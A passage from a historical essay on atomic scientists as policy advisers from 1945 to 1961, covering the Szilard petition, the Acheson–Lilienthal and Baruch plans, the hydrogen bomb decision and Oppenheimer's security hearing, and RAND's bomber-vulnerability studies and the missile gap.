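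Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which he controlled. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Compton to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson was abroad, his assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, the military stopped the collection of signatures, saying the text revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer, who had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb a month earlier, talked Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. He told Teller that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure.

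The petition would probably have changed little even if Truman had read it. The Allies published surrender terms from Potsdam on 26 July and Japan did not accept them, so he could have decided that he had roughly met the petition's main condition. The signers, though, took a risk. Officials later drew up lists sorting them into "Important" and "Not Important", and few continued in weapons work after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they still objected to the weapons.

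### Rotblat's resignation

Most of the scientists who objected stayed at their posts, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, quit. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. In 1944, according to von Hippel, US intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious project, and Rotblat heard Groves tell a dinner party that the Manhattan Project's purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Rotblat then left for Britain. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, wrongly places his departure after Germany's defeat, but agrees with von Hippel that no other scientist left the project on moral grounds.

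The scientists' documents suggest why so few followed Rotblat. Most did not know what he knew about Germany. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Groves also divided the work so finely that many employees did not know they were making a bomb. After Germany surrendered, the war with Japan continued, and the panel reported that some colleagues believed using the bomb would save American lives and make future wars less likely. Bohr's influence was probably another reason. Oppenheimer remembered that Bohr "made the enterprise seem hopeful" to people with misgivings.

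Secrecy also prevented scientists who left from telling the public why. Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. He became influential later, as the first secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences.

### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, and international control quickly became a respectable idea. Byrnes, once a hawk, found that the bomb did not make Soviet diplomats more willing to compromise. In December 1945 he went to Moscow with a version of a plan by Bush, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The United States now needed a detailed proposal, so in January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic policy. The committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee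 Valley Authority, a public power agency.

Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among the five, so he taught the others the subject and did most of the drafting. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they worked on it almost full time for more than seven weeks. They did not have to argue for international control, because their instructions treated it as settled American policy.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that inspection alone would fail. If states owned uranium mines and plutonium plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to detect secret diversions from each plant or guess at the owner's intentions. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any national uranium mine would then be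 a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to prove what it was for.

This required a line between dangerous activities, which only the authority could carry out, and safe ones, which it would license to states. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, lists the dangerous side as uranium and thorium mining, fuel making, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, reactors designed to make weapons plutonium, and research on bomb mechanisms. Small research reactors counted as safe, as did power stations that ran on specially treated fuel. The authority would do its own research, including research on weapons, so that its staff would notice when a new discovery changed which activities were dangerous.

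The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its soil, its rivals would have comparable plants on theirs and some time to respond. The United States would hand over its materials and factories in phases, beginning only after the authority existed. The consultants did not say what would happen to the bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think they left this out deliberately, because some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted to give them to the United Nations.

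### Why denaturing failed

The special treatment, called denaturing, meant mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, so that the fuel would still run a reactor but would not make a bomb. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a government could not remove the added isotope by ordinary chemistry and would have to build a separation plant, which takes time and is hard to hide. The Franck group had mentioned the idea in 1945 and thought developing a purification process would take two or three years.

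Denaturing partly works for uranium, because uranium-235 cannot explode when diluted with enough uranium-238. But inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate because it is a different element. A country that received denatured uranium for its power stations would therefore still end up with bomb material.

Plutonium was the bigger problem. The bomb material is mostly plutonium-239, and the natural candidate for an additive was plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for long. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core. The explosion is then weaker and less predictable, but still a nuclear one. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium* (Jones, 2013) describes an underground test in Nevada in which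 the United States successfully exploded a weapon made with such plutonium, which it kept secret until 1977. The details are disputed, including how much plutonium-240 the weapon contained.

The consultants wrote that a state could remove the additive with a large effort, and that new discoveries might shift the line between safe and dangerous. These qualifications got lost once the State Department published the report on 28 March. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan. Other scientists and Groves criticised it, and Groves convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to examine how much safety it offered. The State Department (1946) then issued a statement on 9 April, also headed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The New York Times headline the next day was "Denaturing Guard on Atom Not Sure". Groves, who had tried to block the consultants' appointment, now had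 an official part in judging their work because of their weakest technical claim.

The error also damaged the design of the plan. In its chapter on safe and dangerous activities, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that an international monopoly over all atomic energy might have such large disadvantages that no effective scheme could be achieved. Denaturing allowed the consultants to leave power stations to individual states. Without it, they would have had to choose between a total monopoly, which they considered unrealistic, and leaving potential bomb material in national hands. Zaidi and Dafoe think people could plausibly have foreseen the problem at the time, but they do not treat it as the reason the negotiations failed.

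### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and let him revise it. Baruch brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy and announced that he would not be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He presented his version in June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan.

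| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The international authority owns them | Private industry runs them under inspection or licence | No international ownership |
| First step | States set up the authority | A survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones | States sign a ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Phased transfer, with the final outcome left vague | The United States keeps them through the early stages | Destroyed within three months |
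| Violations | Other states have warning and plants of their own | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council veto remains |

Baruch made abolishing the veto his central demand. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. After Baruch told the public that abolishing the veto was essential, he found it hard to compromise.

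The survey was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything, and the Americans could then have abandoned the deal and kept the information. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood this as a veto.

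A gentler plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one or two would not have prevented it. Stalin had committed to building a bomb in August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American leaders wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, and many believed Groves's estimate of a long monopoly. Disputes over eastern Europe and Iran were destroying what trust was left.

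Even willing negotiators would have faced two difficulties. The transition to international control had to happen in stages, and each stage would favour one side. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Soviet leaders regarded that exposure as a mortal danger. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that success would have required more than better policymaking. It would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries.

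This judgement rests on one case, and the two writers admit that there is much less historical work on the Soviet side. It is still convincing for 1946, because Stalin's opposition was enough on its own to decide the outcome. It also means that the quality of the scientists' advice made little difference, so one should be careful about blaming them for what happened.

### How officials treated the scientists

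Zaidi and Dafoe found that scientists were indispensable when a government wanted a workable plan. Nobody else could have drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme, and the scientists' forecasts of a Soviet bomb were much better than Groves's.

Officials nonetheless found the scientists easy to dismiss. After meeting members of the atomic scientists' movement in 1946, the diplomat George Kennan called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". After Oppenheimer spoke at a meeting of having blood on his hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking. Some scientists did ask for things no government was going to give. According to the online magazine Inkstick, four at Oak Ridge wrote to 154 prominent people about replacing national sovereignty over war with a world government. But Kennan's remark does not really fit Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants,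 who had left much to national governments because they thought a total monopoly was politically unachievable.

Opponents undermined the scientists more effectively with suspicion than with ridicule. Bohr came under suspicion early, and in 1948 a congressional committee called the physicist Edward Condon "one of the weakest links" in atomic security. The Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. Scientists with foreign friends and progressive politics were easy to portray as security risks, and Groves could win arguments by saying that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence. Bush, Conant and Szilard all doubted his estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but secrecy rules kept them from contesting it effectively.

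The scientists were also slow to react. They were unprepared for the news of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, which turned opinion against sharing anything, and for Baruch's appointment in March. Zaidi and Dafoe reasonably attribute this to the scientists' distance from Truman's inner circle, but the scientists were also busy with another fight.

### Civilian control at home

In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted to govern atomic energy. Younger scientists feared that it would put even university research under military secrecy. Senior scientists disagreed, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. The younger scientists organised at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and a radar laboratory in Massachusetts, and sent representatives to Washington. Within a month the representatives had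 opened a volunteer-run office and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. About thirty of them worked in the capital that autumn, giving interviews and explaining the bomb to members of Congress, who were eager to meet them.

By the end of the year the May–Johnson bill was stuck, and Senator Brien McMahon had introduced an alternative with a civilian commission in charge. The spy scandal revived support for military control, but in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress had taken up the scientists' complaint, and the law reflected it. Without their opposition, the May–Johnson bill would have had a good chance of passing quickly, since the War Department and the best-known physicists supported it.

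The most important difference from the international campaign is that the scientists needed only Congress and the president to agree, not Stalin. They were also trying to stop a bill, which is easier than designing an institution that two hostile governments will trust. They knew firsthand what military secrecy did to research, and they began lobbying before the decision was made, with liberal politicians already on their side. Finally, they were asking for much less. A civilian commission could build as many bombs as a military one, so Congress could agree without giving up any weapons.

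The domestic victory also did some harm to the international campaign. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists devoted far more energy to civilian control than to analysing American plans for international control, and so looked less critically at the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. The two debates became entangled in party politics, and Republicans who backed the military on domestic control sided with it on international control as well.

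The scientists' influence faded once most went back to their universities. Civilian control did not slow the arms race. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

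## The hydrogen bomb decision and the removal of Oppenheimer, 1949–1954

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, shocked Washington, although physicists had predicted its timing fairly closely. The most drastic response proposed was a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which American physicists had studied since 1942 without finding a workable design. The government's scientific advisers disagreed bitterly about the programme, and President Truman sided with those who wanted it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that younger scientists had fought for in 1946, revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance.

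### The General Advisory Committee's report

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, which takes heat. The designers hoped to use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to hundreds of millions of degrees. Deuterium was cheap, and if the design worked, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more. But the deuterium seemed likely to lose heat too quickly to keep burning. Tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, ignites more easily, but reactors had to make it with neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium for atomic bombs.

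In October 1949 the commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to go ahead. Oppenheimer, who had drafted much of the 1946 plan for international control, chaired the nine-member panel. Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) explained in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* that by law the committee advised on "scientific and technical matters". The commission went beyond such matters when it asked whether the United States would ever use a Super and how many atomic bombs one would be worth.

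The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that only a full test could show whether a hydrogen bomb design worked, and that finding a good design might take many tests. It still gave a determined effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present wanted to make that effort. The same report called for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the members were not against nuclear weapons in general.

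Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought it could become "a weapon of genocide", because its only sensible use was to devastate a vast area. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They believed that existing instruments would probably detect a test, so the pledge would not need the foreign inspectors whom Stalin had refused in 1946.

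*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision, identifies weaknesses in the committee's position. Most members had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947, and they did not explain why they now opposed it. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant's opposition seems to have changed Oppenheimer's mind. The two groups also did not settle whether the United States would need the bomb if the Soviet Union got one.

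In December one of the six, Lee DuBridge, compared the Super with the atomic bombs that could be made in its place. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy would destroy 100 times the area. Against any realistic target, he thought, thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced four more. Building one would therefore mean giving up eight atomic bombs for a weapon as effective as thirty. After allowing for other expenses, DuBridge put the Super's advantage at only two or three to one.

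### The campaign for the bomb

The bomb's supporters had started lobbying before the committee met. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed in a memorandum an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and sent it to the National Security Council's executive secretary, who passed it to Truman within days. Edward Teller, who had pursued the Super since the war, argued for it at Los Alamos. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington and told McMahon they feared America might lose a war.

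Lawrence and Alvarez had little evidence for their claim that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority. They pointed out that Peter Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an expert on light elements, and reasoned that a country behind in atomic bombs would try to leap ahead. But Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945. A week after the meeting, McMahon gave the commission their warning as his own.

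The commissioners split three to two against the bomb. On 9 November 1949 their chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman their separate opinions in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). By the end of the month the president had at least five proposals to choose from.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Policy towards the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Renounce the Super unconditionally | Oppenheimer, Conant and four other committee members | Set an example, and rely on atomic bombs to deter |
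| Renounce it if other countries do the same | Fermi and Rabi | Invite a joint pledge and watch for tests |
| Decline to build it for now | Commissioner Henry Smyth | Reopen talks on control, and review the decision if they fail |
| Offer talks first | Commissioner Gordon Dean | Approach Moscow secretly, and build the bomb if it refuses |
| Build it at the highest priority | Strauss, Teller and Lawrence | Assume that a Soviet programme may be well advanced |

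Strauss had at first joined Dean in recommending secret talks. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) dropped the idea and wrote that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. More convincingly, he pointed out that newer studies put the number of Supers that might dangerously pollute the atmosphere at many hundreds, while the commission had warned of perhaps ten. He also noted that a panel including Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended work on the same weapon in June 1945. McMahon asked Truman what moral difference there could be between one Super that burned 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same.

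The committee members had gone home after their October meeting, which Rabi later regretted. He also complained that the other side had broken the rules by lobbying. But Oppenheimer lobbied too, and he had an official channel that Teller and Lawrence lacked.

### Truman's decision

After a senator mentioned the Super on television and the story reached the front page of the Washington Post, Truman barred officials and government advisers from discussing it in public. He referred the question of whether to build it to David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by setting an example. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon, and Truman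 said their paper made a lot of sense.

On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal was reluctant. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he announced that the commission would "continue its work" on the bomb until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a poll taken around that date, 73 per cent approved of building the bomb, although nearly half wanted to try for an agreement with Moscow first.

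Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, the mood of Congress and his trust in Acheson. They doubt that the scientists on either side made the difference. They seem right about the outcome, since McMahon's committee had listed an all-out hydrogen bomb effort among its options in September, before Strauss wrote his memorandum. But without the campaign for the Super, the decision could easily have come a year or more later. Almost nobody had worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, and even Teller had put it last on a list of topics for a September meeting.

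Truman had formally approved only an attempt to find out whether the bomb would work. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review he ordered the same day, quotes a warning that a feasibility programme might settle the larger decisions in advance. The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. The warning proved correct within six weeks, when Truman secretly ordered preparations for production on 10 March, although nobody yet had a design that worked.

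### The Teller–Ulam design

For the next year the technical news was bad for the bomb's supporters. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that a fusion reaction in deuterium would die out. The estimated need for tritium rose, and Dean, now the commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs. A panel under Oppenheimer concluded that the weapon was unlikely within five years and that Los Alamos should concentrate on atomic bombs. After the Korean War began, Hans Bethe, a leading theorist who had refused to join the project, agreed to consult on it, but he hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

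In March 1951 Teller and Ulam found a way round the problem. Earlier designs had used the atomic bomb mainly to heat the fuel. In the new design, X-rays from the atomic explosion would compress the fuel first. Tightly packed nuclei fuse faster, so the fuel can release far more of its energy before it cools or flies apart. The design made the bomb practical and comparatively cheap, though how much of the idea belonged to each man is still disputed. At a meeting in Princeton that June, Oppenheimer warmly supported it. He later called it "technically sweet", and said that when you see such a thing you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. On 1 November 1952 a test called Mike released energy equal to about 10 million tons of TNT.

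The technical doubts had been sound. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that nobody could have predicted when the new idea would come. But the doubts were a poor support for a moral case, because a single invention could remove them. The committee had understood this in 1949, when it put the odds of success above even and opposed the bomb anyway. During 1950 its members found that officials who had rejected their moral argument would still listen to a technical one, and they came to rely on the technical argument more and more. By the time it failed, few of them were still making the moral argument, though it was as strong as before.

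The advisers' change of emphasis also reduced trust in them. Strauss complained that men who had objected on moral grounds were now objecting on scientific ones, and compared relying on them to giving an army to a commander who did not want to fight. When a weapon looks unworkable, advisers who would oppose it even if it worked do better to keep saying so.

### Whether waiting could have produced a ban

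In 1952, opponents made one more attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb. Acheson had appointed a panel on arms control that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. To his surprise, its members wanted to postpone the Mike test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban all hydrogen bomb tests. Like Fermi and Rabi, they thought neither side could develop the weapon without testing it. Nobody important in Washington supported them.

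Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller had lobbied to create, made the best-known case that waiting would have been safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he compares the actual history with two imagined ones in which the United States renounces the Super and the Soviet Union does not. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 used some fusion fuel, but it was no more powerful than a very large atomic bomb that the Americans had tested the previous November. The Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb in November 1955, about twenty months after the Americans tested one that an aircraft could carry. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet test still takes place in November 1955, and the Americans, alarmed by the 1953 explosion, match it within a few months. He thinks it more likely that Soviet scientists would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without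 the Mike test to spur them and provide clues.

York wrote before much was known about the Soviet programme, and later evidence weakens the second scenario. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, recalled in his memoirs that he had worked on it since 1948. He believed that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov also described an attempt to collect fallout from the American Mike test from snow, which failed because a chemist poured the sample down the drain.

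A ban before Stalin's death in March 1953 was therefore very unlikely. The period just afterwards looks more promising, and postponing Mike by even six months would have delayed the test until then. York himself puts the chance of a deal between Eisenhower and Khrushchev at much less than even, which seems fair. But asking would have carried little risk, because the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs whatever the answer. Truman's advisers could not be sure they were ahead, since a Soviet test had just surprised them, but the committee's argument about retaliation did not depend on being ahead.

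Eisenhower considered a halt to testing in the spring of 1954, after fallout from an American test in the Pacific caused an international outcry. He dropped the idea on 23 June, when the Joint Chiefs and Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, objected. The two superpowers did not agree to restrict testing until 1963.

### The security hearing

Oppenheimer had already lost much of his influence. In the spring of 1952 several scientists who favoured the hydrogen bomb wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the General Advisory Committee, and Teller told the FBI he hoped Oppenheimer would be removed from all military work. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer, but Oppenheimer kept his clearance as a consultant.

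In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to Senator McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, citing his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as part of the evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and drew up charges. Most of the charges were about Communist friends and relatives, whom officials had known about for years. The commission also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and had kept obstructing it after Truman's decision. One of the older matters was serious. In 1943 a friend had sounded Oppenheimer out about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he admitted at the hearing that he had lied to security officers about the approach.

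Strauss appointed the three-man panel that heard the case against Oppenheimer in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance and could not see some of the evidence used against him. All eight hostile witnesses had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but at least five other supporters of the bomb, including Dean and the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke in his favour. Teller did the most damage. He said that he would like to see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better and therefore trusted more, and that with Oppenheimer's support after the war the bomb could have been built about four years earlier. In 1952 he had told the FBI that he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal.

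The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one, with Smyth dissenting, and cited defects of character (McMillan, 2018, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Oppenheimer's consulting contract had about a day left, so the commission could have ended his role by letting it expire.

Oppenheimer lost his reputation and his access, partly because of advice he had given in secret at the government's request. It is hard to say how many later advisers kept quiet as a result. The pressure on scientists had begun earlier. Von Hippel notes that the FBI had been watching supporters of arms control closely since the Fuchs case. The government did not drop everyone who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, however, and Rabi, one of those opponents, succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Many physicists shunned Teller, and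 the quarrel divided the profession for more than a generation.

Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision, saying that the commission had violated its own regulations.

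## RAND strategists and the missile gap, 1951–1962

Robert Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers were mostly physicists, who knew how to build nuclear weapons. During the 1950s the US Air Force also came to rely on civilians who studied how to protect the weapons, what they would cost and how a war might start. Many of these strategists worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. The Army Air Forces had set up Project RAND (short for research and development) in 1945 to retain wartime scientific talent. It became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948, with the Air Force as its main client, and hired economists, mathematicians and social scientists alongside engineers. RAND's strategists held no government office, but they were inside advisers, with security clearances and access to secret plans.

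Albert Wohlstetter, one of the most influential RAND strategists, joined in 1951 at 37. He had studied mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory and tried to mass-produce prefabricated houses, according to *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), Zarate and Sokolski's admiring edition of his and his wife Roberta's writings.

### Where to put the bombers

In May 1951 the head of RAND's economics division offered Wohlstetter an Air Force question to study, which was how the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, should base itself overseas. Wohlstetter at first thought it was a routine logistics problem.

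The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47 bombers by 1956. Without refuelling, a B-47 could attack targets up to about 1,750 nautical miles away and return. In peacetime most of the bombers would stay on 30 bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet targets. If war broke out, nearly all of them would move to a network of about 70 bases overseas. In a single year, Congress had already voted $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad.

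*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared this plan with several alternatives. For each, it considered the distance from the bases to the targets, the best entry points into Soviet airspace, American supplies and Soviet airfields. It then calculated the cost of using each system to destroy the same set of targets, including bombers lost on the ground as well as in the air.

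Bombers that flew from the United States and refuelled in the air would be relatively safe, but they needed a great many tankers. Extending a B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten. Overseas bases reduced the need for tankers but put the bombers close to Soviet airfields. Wohlstetter's team recommended keeping the bombers at home and landing them overseas only to refuel. They would spend just two or three hours at the bases nearest Soviet territory, so an attacker would usually find those bases empty. A bombing campaign that relied on tankers instead would cost more than three times as much.

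### How many bombers would survive

Even the bases at home were in danger. The 1,600 bombers were spread over 30 bases, or about 53 per base. Wohlstetter's team calculated that a single 40-kiloton bomb, about three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on a typical base. With 120 bombs, the Soviet Union could send four to each base, and only one of the four would have to get through to do that much damage.

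After allowing for Soviet bombers that turned back or were shot down, the team estimated that such an attack could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the losses would fall below 20 per cent.

| Force on the home bases | Share lost | Bombers left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 bombers, too little warning | 75–85% | 240–400 |
| 2,400 bombers on the same bases, too little warning | 75–85% (assumed) | 360–600 |
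| 1,600 bombers, enough warning | Under 20% | More than 1,280 |

Buying 800 more bombers would therefore add at most 200 survivors, while giving the original force enough warning would add at least 880. Under the Air Force's plan, the survivors would then fly to overseas bases, where warning would be too short for an evacuation and a small number of bombs could destroy most of them.

The size of a force before an attack was therefore a poor guide to how well it could deter one. A country needed a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Judging forces by what would survive also changed which spending was good value. Wohlstetter's team found that better defences for overseas bases would raise the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 per cent.

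### The briefing campaign

The Air Force had asked for the study, and its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had it sped up in 1952, according to RAND. Many officers still rejected the conclusions at first. The team summarised its findings in March 1953 and spent several months presenting them to the Air Staff and Air Force commands. By late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main recommendation and begun planning to move its primary bases to the United States, so the full report, published in April 1954, described the old plan as "formerly programmed".

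The recommendation was unusually easy to accept because it required roughly the number of bombers the Air Force already intended to buy, slightly fewer tankers, and overseas sites already in the plan. Wohlstetter and colleagues also acknowledged that the growing Soviet stockpile was changing the plan anyway, and that the heavy bombers were due to operate much as they suggested. The Air Force would probably have pulled its bombers back eventually, but the briefings came while it was still spending heavily on overseas bases and very likely hastened the change.

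### From bombers to missiles

Radar could detect approaching bombers hours before they arrived, but an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would reach its target in about half an hour. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against such missiles. Early ICBMs would be inaccurate, but a hydrogen bomb could destroy an airfield even if it missed by a wide margin.

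A second RAND study, finished in 1956, proposed more than fifty protective measures, including backup airfields, dispersed bases and underground missile silos. Most engineers thought a structure could withstand at most 30 or 40 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with the team, designed a silo that could withstand 200. The team cautioned that the bombers' vulnerability did not mean a Soviet attack was imminent, since that depended on Soviet intentions.

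*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) took the argument to the public. It disputed the assumption, held by many politicians and writers, that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. Wohlstetter argued that a government in a desperate position might see a surprise attack as its least bad option, as Japan's leaders had before Pearl Harbor. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought this showed little imagination about what nuclear war would be like for the side that started it. Blackett had a point, because even a few surviving bombers could have destroyed several Soviet cities. But protecting the bombers cost little compared with the harm that could have come from overestimating Soviet caution.

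The same reasoning reached President Eisenhower through an official panel. In April 1957 the National Security Council ordered several studies of fallout shelters and civil defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. H. Rowan Gaither, who also chaired RAND's board, led one of these studies, and his Security Resources Panel widened its subject to include the survival of the bomber force. More than ninety people took part. The panel presented *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report, on 7 November, five weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

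The panel warned that Soviet missiles might destroy most of the bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended better warning and dispersal, which followed directly from the basing study. It also wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. More missiles would help only if they could survive an attack, but it was much easier to explain to the public how many missiles each side had than how many would survive.

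### Forecasts and findings

Before the 1960 election, John F. Kennedy made an issue of the supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs, which became known as the missile gap. The intelligence agencies disagreed widely about its size. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) contains the forecasts made in 1960.

| Agency | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | Estimate in June 1961 | Estimate in September 1961 |
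|---|---|---|---|
| CIA (from June 1961, the agencies' joint figure) | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 | About 50 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | No more than a few | Accepted the joint figure |
| State Department | – | 75–125 | Accepted the joint figure |

The June figures were based on very little evidence. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies admitted that they could not confirm the location of any ICBM launch site apart from the test range. They based their estimate on their sense of the programme's pace and a judgement about how much they had probably missed. The CIA (1961) explained in an annex that it had good production figures for Soviet bombers but had to estimate missile strength largely from indirect evidence.

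By September new evidence, much of it from reconnaissance satellites, had shown the agencies what the sites looked like and how few there were. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to wait for a better model. The Soviet Union had meanwhile built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Its threat to America's allies was therefore about as large as the agencies had believed.

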